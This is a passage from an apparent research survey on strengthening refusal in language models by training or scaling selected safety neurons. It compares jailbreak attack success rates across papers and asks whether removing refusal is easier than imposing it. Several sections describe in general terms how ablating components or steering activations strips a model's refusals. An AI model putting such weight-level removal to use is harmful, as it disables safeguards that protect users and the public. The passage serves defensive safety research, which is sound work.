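| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 23.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 1.6% | 19.2% | 67.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.1% | 0.8% | 13.0% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 25.2% | 1.9% | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1.3% |
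| Gemma 2B | 22.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.0% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 44.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.9% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| Average | 44.5% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 50.4% | 1.1% |

Training 0.4 million parameters did almost as well as training all 7.6 billion weights of an average model. The models evidently learned to refuse disguised requests even though none of the training prompts were disguised. However, WildJailbreak pairs plain requests with disguised versions of them. The test prompts do not appear in the training set, but some of the underlying requests might, which would weaken the test. The results were similar on JailBreakV-28k, where *NeST* lowered the average from 38.7% to 1.5%.

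The comparison with LoRA is less clear. *NeST* had a lower attack success rate on all ten models, but the reported number of parameters trained with LoRA ranges from 0.5 million for Qwen2.5 7B to 18.8 million for Qwen2.5 14B. Rank-1 additions should need only about one and a half times as many parameters for the larger model as for the smaller one, so the LoRA setup probably varied between models. LoRA also did much better on JailBreakV-28k, where its attack success rate averaged 5.0%, and it beat *NeST* there on both Qwen2.5 models.

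The method also reduced the average attack success rate from 55.3% to 1.1% on four models that accept images and have up to 27 billion parameters. The attacks included some that put the request in a picture. Developers can reuse the groups to repair a model if later fine-tuning makes it less safe.

#### How much the threshold and the grouping matter

A lower probe threshold, which admits more neurons, gave a lower average attack success rate. For Gemma 7B, which had the weakest result in the table, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 cut the rate from 5.3% to 2.0%, and raising it from 3 to 4 increased the rate to 9.2%.

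How the neurons were grouped had a smaller effect. Behrouzi and colleagues tried putting all the selected neurons in each layer into one group, and also giving every neuron its own update.

| Updates | Average attack success rate | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 1.5% | 0.3 million |
| One per group (standard) | 1.1% | 0.4 million |
| One per neuron | 0.3% | 5.3 million |

The 0.3 million in the first row is probably too high. It includes 1.7 million for Gemma 7B, where a single group per layer should need about 0.2 million.

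The standard grouping did better than one group per layer on six models and worse on four, so there is little evidence that sorting neurons by activation profile makes the model safer. Separate updates gave the best average, ahead of full fine-tuning. Behrouzi's group suggest overfitting because separate updates did worse than the standard method on three models, but the largest of these differences is 0.4 points, or four prompts out of 1,000. Grouping mainly reduces the size of the update to train and store, which may not matter much because even 5.3 million numbers are less than 0.1% of an average model in the study.

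### SN-Tune and the rerun that failed

SN-Tune, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, is simpler. It finds neurons with the removal score and trains their weights directly, without grouping them. Training makes one pass over only 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful request.

The reported gains are very large for so little training. The next table gives the attack success rate averaged over direct requests and three attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). The last three models in the table had no safety training beforehand.

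| Model | Before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 93.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B base | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 100.0% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B base | 100.0% | 13.8% |

Training took two to four minutes per model. Zhao's group also tested Circuit Breaker, a 2024 method that trains add-on weights to interrupt harmful replies. SN-Tune did slightly better than Circuit Breaker on the three chat models and far better on the base models.

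When Behrouzi and colleagues reran SN-Tune, it instead raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 50.4% and lowered the average on JailBreakV-28k only from 38.7% to 33.2%. Seven of the ten models became easier to attack on WildJailbreak, although the difference for Qwen2.5 14B was just half a percentage point. Training a model to refuse should not make it easier to attack, so either the method does not transfer to these models or something went wrong in the rerun.

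The tests were different, and Behrouzi's was probably harder. Circuit Breaker scored between 3% and 10% on the chat models in the SN-Tune paper but averaged 27.1% in Behrouzi's experiments, even with its original training setup. Zhao's group also judged replies by searching for keywords, which a model can quickly learn from training on 50 refusals. In the rerun, SN-Tune looked much better with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. A harder test or a stricter judge can explain why the gains were smaller, but not why Phi-4 went from 25.2% to 56.1%, because the test and the judge were the same before and after training.

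The training setup is a more likely cause. Behrouzi's group list the data and number of epochs for the other methods but not for SN-Tune, so it is unclear whether they used 50 documents or their own 20,000 examples. This could matter a lot because SN-Tune seems to work only within a narrow range of settings. In the original paper's tests on Llama 2 7B base, ten epochs reduced both the attack success rate and the general ability score to zero, so the model was safe only because it could no longer answer anything. There is also no mention of harmless examples in the training set, and without them nothing in the loss stops a model from drifting toward refusing everything.

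Another of those results is hard to explain. Three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ reduced the general score from about 30 to 6.8, while the recommended single epoch at $10^{-6}$ left it intact. How far the weights move depends roughly on the learning rate times the number of steps, so the damaging run should have moved them only about a third as far as the harmless one. Some other setting may also have differed, which would make the method hard to reproduce.

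The choice of neurons is another possible cause. The rerun trained 598.6 million parameters in Phi-4-mini, about 16% of the model, compared with roughly 0.5% in the original paper, so the selection did not work as intended, at least in that model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also reports that neurons found by removal were not effective in its patching test. This is only indirect evidence, because a neuron that fails that test might still be worth training.

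The two papers have no model in common, so neither result refutes the other. In the rerun, SN-Tune did best on the two Llama models, which are the most closely related to a model in the original paper. Running the original code on Llama 3 8B and testing the resulting model on WildJailbreak would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Until someone does this, the original paper's figures are weak evidence for how well SN-Tune works on other models.

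### Refusals that the model writes itself

SafeTuning takes its training examples from the model it is meant to protect. Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, argue that public fine-tuning datasets are often worded quite differently from a model's own replies, so training on them would change the model's style as well as its safety. The researchers instead steer the model's safety neurons toward refusal while it answers harmful prompts, collect 300 of the resulting refusals, and train the model to give them without the steering.

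For each layer, they select the 3% of MLP neurons with the largest outputs on harmful prompts, then discard those that also rank high on harmless ones. Training changes both what a selected neuron adds to the residual stream and the input weights that activate it, whereas *NeST* changes only the input weights.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B before | After | Llama 2 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
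| GCG | 33% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| PAIR | 66% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random search | 95% | 13% | 69% | 1% |
| AIM (a fixed role-play prompt) | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are based on whether refusal phrases appear near the start of the reply, which favors a model that has just been trained on its own refusals. But a second language model also scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's average under the random-search attack fell from 4.64 to 1.46, so the improvement isn't just in the wording.

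When the researchers started from the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 3%, they trained fewer than 0.1% of all neurons and still made Vicuna safer. Starting from a much larger share worked less well. They suggest this is because the lists for harmful and harmless prompts then overlap more, so discarding the shared neurons also discards useful ones.

### Carrying refusal over to other languages

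Zhang and colleagues use masked training to make models safer in languages such as Thai, Bengali and Nepali. They look for safety neurons only in attention, by measuring the effect of removing each one. More than 90% of the neurons that ranked highest on jailbreak prompts also ranked highest on ordinary prompts, so they discard the neurons that appear in both groups. Li, Su and colleagues found a similar overlap with the removal score in SN-Tune.

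The remaining neurons matter for safety. Disabling them in Qwen3 8B raised its average attack success rate across languages from 15.6% to 41.5%, while disabling the same number of random neurons left it at 15.4%. Responses also tended to be safer in languages that shared more safety neurons with English. The group therefore translate 802 English jailbreak prompts and their refusals, then train only the English safety neurons on all the languages together. They expect prompts in the other languages to start activating more of these neurons. The training changes less than 0.6% of the parameters, and they report that it improved safety in the other languages more than existing methods did.

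### Learning a scaling factor instead of new weights

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines training with amplification. It freezes the weights and trains only a scaling factor for each selected neuron. It selects two sets of neurons, those that matter for safe replies to attacks and those that matter for useful answers to ordinary questions, and adjusts both together.

To find the safety neurons, they compare a harmful question $q$ on its own with the same question after an attack prompt $p$. If a neuron's activation is $v_q$ in the first case and $v_{pq}$ in the second, its score is essentially

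$$C=(v_{pq}-v_q)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\Big|_{v=v_q+s\,(v_{pq}-v_q)}\,ds$$

where $P$ is the probability of a safe reply when the model sees both $p$ and $q$. The integral adds up the effect of moving the activation gradually from one value to the other. A neuron scores high if the attack changes its activation and that change affects the safe reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons are most numerous around layer 13, the layer that the single-layer scaling test had also picked out.

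The training uses meta-learning, a technique for finding settings that adapt well to new examples. An inner loop copies the current factors and improves the copy on one batch of safety and utility examples. An outer loop tests the improved copy on different examples and uses the resulting loss to correct the original factors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

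The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Depending on the settings, 64 to 104 neurons belong to both sets. Pan's group expect one goal to raise these neurons' factors and the other to lower them, so that the factors usually end up close to 1.

On SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions combined with attack prompts, the method raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 49.7%, so about half the attacks still got through. Using 2,000 safety neurons instead of 500, along with 500 utility neurons, raised the rate to 83.7% but made the text more repetitive.

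Without the learned adjustment, the method raised the refusal rate to 93.7%, but the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety, fell from 5.3 bits to 1.7. Entropy this low suggests that much of the output was repetitive text rather than proper refusals. Learned factors avoided most of this damage, which is good evidence for learning the size of each change from data.

### Training and amplifying the same neurons

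Most comparisons between training and amplification also differ in which neurons they use. *SafeNexus* is an exception. Yu and colleagues found neurons that matter for safety in text, images and audio, then either tripled their activations or trained them. The trained version uses LoRA with a mask:

$$W'=W_0+\frac{\beta}{r}\,(M\odot B)\,A$$

Each row of the weight matrix $W_0$ belongs to one neuron. The two thin matrices are $B$ and $A$, the rank $r$ is 16 or 32, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The mask $M$ sets the rows of $B$ to zero for unselected neurons, so their weights cannot change. Each selected neuron gets its own mixture of the $r$ rows of $A$, which gives it more freedom than in *NeST*, where all neurons in a group receive the same vector. The method trains about 0.05% as many parameters as the language model contains.

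The table shows the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench over four combinations of text, image and audio.

| Model | Original | Activations tripled | Neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 27.7% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 49.9% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

Training did better than tripling on all three models, most clearly on MiniCPM, for which a factor of 3 may have been a poor choice. Yu's group say they added the trained version because a single factor is inflexible. However, the training prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, which favors training. On a set of spoken jailbreaks from another source, tripling worked better for Qwen (9.7% against 15.4%), but training still did better on the other two models.

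Training amplified the selected neurons in Qwen, which then responded more strongly to text, images and audio, especially in layers 19 to 27. The size of the increase depended on the examples.

### Whether the choice of neurons matters

These results do not yet show that the training's success depends on finding the right neurons. Training any small set of weights on these examples might strengthen refusal equally well. Testing this requires training the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the same data.

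For this control, Yu and colleagues randomly chose as many neurons from each layer as their method had selected there and kept the training settings the same.

| Model and test set | Original | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Omni-SafetyBench | 29.1% | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Lingua-SafetyBench | 29.7% | 25.1% | 12.5% |
| VITA-1.5, Omni-SafetyBench | 27.7% | 17.9% | 1.6% |
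| VITA-1.5, Lingua-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% |

Training random neurons produced between about a fifth and two-fifths of the improvement gained by training the selected ones. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the training examples alone, but most of it depends on which neurons are trained.

It is less certain that the selected neurons work better *because* they are safety neurons. The method picks neurons with a large output, and such neurons may be easier to train whatever they do. If training changes a gate row by a small vector $\delta$, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by about

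$$\sigma'(g\cdot x)\,(\delta\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,w$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. The same $\delta$ has a larger effect on a neuron with a long output column $w$ or a large up value $u\cdot x$. Random neurons will usually have less influence by this measure. A fairer control would train neurons with equally large outputs that the method rejected because they are just as active on ordinary prompts.

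Yu's group also found that training only the selected neurons beat full fine-tuning and unmasked LoRA on both models. On Omni-SafetyBench, full fine-tuning left Qwen at 7.3% and unmasked LoRA left it at 8.9%. But the learning rates for Qwen were $10^{-4}$ for the selected neurons, $10^{-5}$ for unmasked LoRA and $5\times10^{-8}$ for full fine-tuning, so the broader methods may have needed more training. The comparison with the random control avoids this problem because both used the same learning rate.

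The other methods provide less evidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared their neurons with random ones only when disabling them, not when training them. Pan and colleagues report that without their selection step, Llama 3.1 8B with learned scaling factors refused only 8.5% of the attacks, slightly fewer than the original model. This could be a random control, but they don't say which neurons they scaled instead.

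Behrouzi and colleagues did not test *NeST* with randomly chosen neurons, and some of their results suggest that the exact choice may not matter much. Full fine-tuning on the same examples, which involves no selection, worked just as well. Lowering the selection threshold also helped, although the extra neurons had a weaker connection to harmful prompts. Repeating *NeST* with random neurons from the same layers would take little compute, because it would train only about 0.4 million parameters per model.

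## Is strengthening refusal as easy as removing it?

Attack research has generally found that people with access to a model's weights can easily remove most of its refusals. This doesn't settle whether strengthening refusal is harder, because the two aims differ. Removal succeeds if the model carries out requests it used to decline, while strengthening requires the model to withhold the harmful answer, write a coherent refusal, and keep answering harmless requests. The studies that seem to disagree about which is easier mostly measured different requirements.

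### Moving a model between answering and refusing

Liu and colleagues compared strengthening refusal with removing it in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (August 2026), the study that recovered withheld answers from a model's internal state. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each two-option question twice. One prompt told it to reply with exactly A or B, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output only the word REFUSE. In the pairs they used, the model obeyed both prompts. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

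They then copied the residual stream at one layer from one run into the same place in the other. Copying from the answering run into the refusing run tests how easily the model can be made to answer, and the reverse copy tests how easily refusal can be restored. A reply counts as an answer if it begins with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "refuse" or "sorry", so one reply can count as both. The table shows the results of copying only the state at the last prompt token.

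| Copy | Layer | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering run into refusing run | 22 or 26 | 100% | 50% |
| Refusing run into answering run | 16 | 50% | 0% |
| | 22 | 34% | 0% |
| | 26 | 0% | 0% |

Liu's group concludes that releasing an answer takes a very local edit, while suppressing it again takes a broader one. The table supports only part of this. Copying one state at layer 26 stopped the model from ever giving the correct answer, so suppression was just as local as release. But copying one state never produced a refusal at any layer. Release was also incomplete, since half of the replies that gave the answer still contained refusal wording.

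The paper's other main measure has a similar problem. This measure is how often the model's scores at the last token favor the correct letter over the wrong one, which was 100% in the answering run and 50%, or chance, in the refusing run. Copying from the answering run into the refusing run gave 100%, and copying the other way gave 50%. The paper treats this difference as evidence of asymmetry, but each copy reproduced the value of the run it came from, as a symmetric switch would.

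#### Copying more positions

The evidence of an asymmetry is better for writing the refusal. The next table shows the shares of correct answers and refusals as the group copied more positions from the refusing run into the answering run.

| Positions copied | Layer 16, answers / refusals | Layer 22, answers / refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 50% / 0% | 34% / 0% |
| Last two | 17% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
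| Last three | 0% / 84% | 0% / 17% |
| Last four | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Restoring refusal took three token positions, which are the part of the chat template that marks the start of the model's reply. This worked in 84% of cases at layer 16 and 17% at layer 22. Cleanly removing refusal also took three positions but was more reliable. At both layers, the model gave the correct answer every time, with no refusal wording left.

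At layer 16, copying a fourth position reversed the effect, and the model answered every question again. This is odd because the fourth state also came from the run in which the model refused. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to interference between positions, but they did not test other combinations, such as skipping the third position. Because copying one more position reversed the result, it is a poor guide to how much of the model is needed for a refusal.

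At the same three positions in layer 16, they also tried copying only the attention output, only the MLP output or only a single head's output instead of the full residual stream. None of these changed anything in either direction. No single head restored refusal in any of the five models they checked. This is only weak evidence against amplifying heads, because the full stream contains everything the earlier layers have added, and one layer's attention output is only a small part of that. The methods that amplify heads also edit dozens of them across many layers.

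### Whether the asymmetry is specific to refusal

Liu's group tested whether any strong instruction is easier to undo than to impose by replacing the instruction to withhold the answer with one to give the wrong letter. In this control, imposing the instruction was no harder than undoing it. Copying a single position switched Qwen2.5-7B completely in both directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it imposed the wrong letter every time and restored the right one in 83% of cases.

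However, the wrong letter is still one of the two options, A or B, whereas a refusal is neither. An instruction to output a word such as PASS or SKIP makes a fairer comparison. The group tried several of these instructions, and copying one position was always enough to restore the correct answer, but they don't report copying in the other direction, to impose the word. If imposing PASS also took three positions, the asymmetry would have more to do with the form of the output than with refusal.

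Another control suggests that the form of the reply matters. When the replies were whole sentences instead of single letters, copying one position still controlled which letter came first, in both directions. It produced the exact sentence with the wrong answer every time, but restored the exact sentence with the right answer in only 17% of cases. The instruction was therefore easier to impose than to undo, even though this task did not involve refusal.

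### Harmful requests and other models

The multiple-choice questions were innocuous, so Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on requests for harmful speeches, discussion threads and blog posts. They started with 108 pairs of prompts and kept the 66 for which the model reliably answered one prompt and refused the other. Forty of these pairs asked for speeches. They left out emails and articles because the model's refusals of those were unstable.

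| Layer | Copying from the answering run gave a harmful answer | Copying from the refusing run gave a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 45% |
| 22 | 62% | 2% |
| 26 | 59% | 0% |

On a larger set of 283 pairs, nearly all speeches, the figures at layer 16 were 67% and 51%. So the asymmetry is modest at layer 16 and almost total ten layers later. This may be because an opening word such as "Ladies" commits the model to giving a speech, while an opening "I" does not commit it to refusing, but the group did not test this. These are also the prompts on which the model behaved most consistently, so they don't show how common the pattern is among harmful requests in general.

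The group also tested other models. The table below shows the best results from copying a single position and the effect of adding or removing the average difference between the refusing and answering states.

| Model | Answers released | Refusals restored | Removing the average difference | Adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | Answers return | Refusals at high strength |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 17% | Answers return | Refusals at layer 16 |
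| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | Half the answers return | Refusals at layer 16 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | 0% | Answers return | No refusals |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 100% | 0% | Answers return | No refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | No change | No change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | No change | No change |

The tests with the average difference separate suppression from refusal especially clearly. If $\bar s$ is the average difference and $h$ is the state in the answering run, the edited state is

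$$h' = h + \lambda\,\bar s$$

In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16, $\lambda=0.5$ stopped all correct answers, but refusals reached 84% only at $\lambda=2$. Inducing refusal therefore took a push about four times as strong as stopping correct answers did, and equal to twice the normal difference between the two states.

Results from the two larger Qwen models are harder to interpret. Their refusing and answering states also differed mostly along a single direction, yet adding or removing that direction did nothing, so removal was no easier than strengthening. The choice of layers may explain this. The group report these edits for layers 16, 22 and 26, which are late in the 28-layer 7B model but in the first half of the 64-layer 32B model. When they later copied states at layers 40 to 58 of the 32B model, the correct letter reappeared in the model's internal scores. They don't report trying the average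 difference at those layers.

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the controlled multiple-choice setting. They also warn that they developed their prompts and chose their layers on Qwen2.5-7B, so some differences between model families may come from the procedure. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that stopping an answer is easier than producing a refusal, but weaker evidence that removing refusal is easier than imposing it.

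### The case for strengthening being easier

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result, that strengthening refusal is easier than removing it when measured by the number of layers edited. As Wang and colleagues restate it in their study of 14 languages, inducing refusal requires adding the refusal direction at only one layer, whereas removing refusal requires acting at every layer. This makes sense because the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer stays in it and every later layer can read it. After an edit removes the direction at only one layer, later heads and neurons can write it again.

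Wang's group then added refusal directions taken from English, German or Thai prompts, and compliance with harmful requests fell to near zero in most languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The group describes adding and removing the direction as symmetric.

In another of their experiments, restoring refusal was often easier than removing it. They measured the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful prompts it complied with and on those it refused. Applying this difference to the states for prompts the model had complied with restored refusal in 75 to 100% of cases, across three models and six languages. The opposite shift produced compliance in only about 20 to 40% of cases in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, although Llama 3.1 complied more than 65% of the time in five of the six languages.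 Some of these percentages are probably based on very few prompts, since Gemma 2 originally complied with only about eight of the harmful German prompts.

The single-layer result doesn't contradict *Broken Symmetry*, partly because the two papers use "local" differently. Adding the direction changes one layer but every token position, including each new token of the reply, so it keeps influencing the model as it writes its refusal. Liu's group copied states at no more than four positions, all before the reply began. An experiment that varied the number of layers and positions together would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

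The more important difference is that Wang's group added the direction only to harmful prompts, for which every refusal counts as a success. When Arditi's group added it to harmless prompts, the models refused those as well. Both findings can therefore be true, because it is easy to force a model to refuse but hard to make it refuse only harmful prompts.

#### Why a stronger push does not make refusal selective

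*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Its test set has 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unedited model refused, harmful prompts it answered, harmless prompts it refused, and harmless prompts it answered. The unedited model is therefore right on exactly half of them. When the researchers added a refusal direction at one layer, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two rates was widest at medium strength and closed as the strength increased further. A strong enough edit makes the model refuse every prompt, which is also right exactly half the time, so its accuracy is the same as before the edit.

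A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose each prompt has a refusal score and the language model refuses when the score is above 2. Scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with means of 2 and 0, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. An edit adds the same amount to every score.

| Amount added | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in percentage points |
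|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

At −4, the model answers everything, which is all that somebody removing refusal wants, since the model was supposed to answer harmless requests anyway. At +4, it refuses almost everything and is useless. Only strengthening requires the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it would be harder than removal even if the model's internals were perfectly symmetric.

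To do better, a method has to widen the gap between the two groups of scores. If it raised the harmful mean from 2 to 4 and left the harmless mean at 0, the model would refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Unlike adding a constant, scaling and training can do this, as the earlier examples showed.

### Removing and amplifying the same components

Chu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they both removed and amplified the components they had identified as carrying refusal. In one experiment, they zeroed the top 1%, 3% or 5% of these components and counted safe replies under the GCG attack. The last column of the table shows the effect of scaling up both kinds of head and the safety neurons. They measured this effect in a separate run with a slightly different starting point.

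| Model | Original | 1% zeroed | 3% zeroed | 5% zeroed | Before and after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 75% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 72% → 97% |
| LLaMA-2 | 54% | 40% | 32% | 16% | 55% → 95% |
| Mistral | 51% | 14% | 3% | 0% | 40% → 87% |
| Guanaco | 3% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen3 | 55% | 19% | 12% | 9% | 53% → 100% |

Zeroing 1% of the components cut LLaMA-3's share of safe replies from 75% to 2%, but LLaMA-2's fell only from 54% to 40%. Guanaco's rose from 3% to 9%, which is probably noise. Chu's group conclude that the components are not redundant. This fits LLaMA-3, but LLaMA-2 still gave some safe replies with 5% of the components zeroed, so it must have other ways to refuse or avoid harm.

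The raw changes are not directly comparable, because a model that starts with 75% safe replies has more room to fall than to rise. It is fairer to compare the share of safe replies eliminated by zeroing 3% of the components with the share of unsafe replies eliminated by amplification. These shares were 97% and 89% for LLaMA-3, 41% and 89% for LLaMA-2, 94% and 78% for Mistral, 97% and 85% for Qwen2.5, and 78% and 100% for Qwen3. Guanaco had too few safe replies to compare. By this measure, removal had the larger effect in three models and amplification in two, so neither was consistently easier.

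This comparison is somewhat biased toward amplification. It includes only attack prompts, so it doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests. Chu's group had also optimized the attack strings against the original models. And the two edits cover slightly different sets of components, since amplification covered the top 3% of heads but only the top 1% of neurons.

Removal is also hard to overdo. Apart from noise, zeroing more components never made a model safer again. Someone removing refusal can therefore just set components to zero, while amplifying it requires finding a factor that is not too high for the particular model.

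### Suppressing harm and producing refusal separately

If withholding an answer and writing a refusal are different tasks, a defense might work better with a separate mechanism for each. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, built such a defense using sparse autoencoder features. They argue that a disguised request can support a harmful continuation so strongly that adding a refusal signal alone is not enough.

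To suppress the harmful answer, their method has the model internally generate up to the first 32 tokens of a reply. It estimates which features contribute most to those tokens, sets a small number of them to zero (12 in the main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base) and generates the reply again. These features vary with the prompt. To produce a refusal, the method increases a fixed set of features that are more active in example refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers. The main model needed only two of these, and only during the first eight tokens of the reply.

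Ding's group tested the method on GUISE, their own collection of 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks such as screenwriting. They sorted replies into four categories instead of only safe and unsafe.

| Model | Harmful | Refusal | Safe without refusing | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, original | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| With REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
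| Qwen3.5-2B-Base, original | 88.7% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| With REINS | 24.8% | 43.9% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B (chat model), original | 82.0% | 3.0% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| With REINS | 51.7% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 8.0% |

When Ding and colleagues only suppressed the harmful features, the model gave fewer harmful replies, but many of the new replies were safe without being refusals. Strengthening only the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. Only the combination gave both few harmful replies and many refusals. This agrees with *Broken Symmetry*, where stopping the model from answering often did not make it refuse, although the two studies used different models and interventions.

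The four categories also show a failure that a simple safety rate does not. CorrSteer-A, another steering method in the comparison, reduced harmful replies on AdvBench from 49.1% to zero, but only by making every reply unusable.

These results are less informative about strengthening an existing refusal mechanism, because the two Qwen models are base models that hardly ever refused in the first place. The only chat model was small and still gave harmful replies to about half the prompts. The comparison with earlier work is also flawed, because Ding's group tested a version of O'Brien's method that holds its selected features at a negative value, whereas O'Brien and colleagues held a refusal feature at a high positive one. That version's poor result therefore doesn't show that strengthening refusal features alone is too weak.

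Combining the two mechanisms still did not make the model selective. Each GUISE prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and Qwen3.5-4B-Base refused 22.3% of these counterparts, up from 3.7%. Adding a detector that switches the method on only for suspicious prompts lowered this to 4.7%, and the share of harmful replies stayed almost the same, at 26.7%. The detector fired on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts, but Ding's group had calibrated it on other prompts from the same collection, so this is a fairly easy test. The design has a separate component for each of the three requirements of strengthening.

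### Why removal might be easier

The clearest reason is that people who strengthen refusal have different aims from people who remove it, which is true regardless of how any particular model works. Several other explanations concern the model itself, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Refusal may depend on a chain of steps. If a signal passes through detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads in turn, silencing any one of them stops the signal, but strengthening one helps only if the others still work. Researchers have partly tested this. Ablation experiments by Chu's group support it, especially the collapse of LLaMA-3. So do weight-copying experiments by Zong and colleagues, in which blocks of layers transferred much more refusal together than separately.

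But a simple chain doesn't fit all the evidence. LLaMA-2 kept most of its safe replies after losing 1% of the components. LLaMA-3 collapsed most sharply under ablation, even though swapping its detection heads' output barely affected its refusal heads. Most models probably have several partly separate routes to refusal, and the number seems to vary.

Chen and colleagues showed that changing small parts of a network can also increase refusal. They copied neuron activations into models without safety training. But those activations came from a safety-trained model reading the same text, so they already contained the decision about when to refuse. Multiplying activations by a fixed number does not add that information.

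Amplification also has an upper limit. A model that already refuses every plainly worded harmful request can't improve on those requests. For models under attack, tests with larger factors confirmed that the benefit stops and often reverses, but didn't show whether normalization is the cause. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) tested one prompt and found that doubling selected neurons gave a firmer refusal in one small model and repetitive text in another.

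A related explanation is that later layers learned to work with signals of a normal size and respond unpredictably to larger ones. This is plausible but has not been tested directly. It would help explain why *Tripwire*'s clamp at normal values does less damage than O'Brien's stronger one, but the two methods differ in many other ways. It fits *Broken Symmetry* less well. The model had produced all the states that Liu's group copied, yet copying three of them together restored refusal in only 84% of cases, and copying four restored none. Each state was normal by itself, so the combination must have caused the failure. Researchers could test the explanation by amplifying the same components while keeping each layer's input within its usual range, and checking whether the collapse at high factors disappears.

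Liu and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Safety training may leave the model's knowledge of the answer largely intact and add a refusal behavior that is spread over many positions. Getting the model to answer would then restore something it had learned thoroughly before safety training, while getting it to refuse would require reassembling the newer behavior from its parts. They have not tested this idea, but they propose comparing two versions of the same base model, one trained only on example replies and the other also trained with reinforcement learning.

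## What strengthening costs in helpfulness

A strengthened model can lose ability, so that it answers questions less accurately or writes worse text, and it can refuse harmless requests. Either problem can occur almost without the other, as Pan and colleagues found when they tested two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B. DINM edits weights within a single layer. When it changed a fifth of that layer's weights, the model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 64% to 60%, but the model refused 86% of the harmless instructions in Alpaca. SCANS, which steers the model with refusal vectors, caused no refusals of those instructions, but MMLU accuracy fell to 39% and the model's text became very repetitive.

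The DINM result may reflect how MMLU was scored. Many MMLU tests only compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D, without having it write a reply. If Pan's group scored it this way, the model could not lose points by refusing questions.

### How researchers measure ability

Researchers usually measure helpfulness by accuracy on standard benchmarks. Besides MMLU, these include ARC, which covers school science, and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande test everyday reasoning, such as how to use an object or which person a pronoun refers to.

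Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia:

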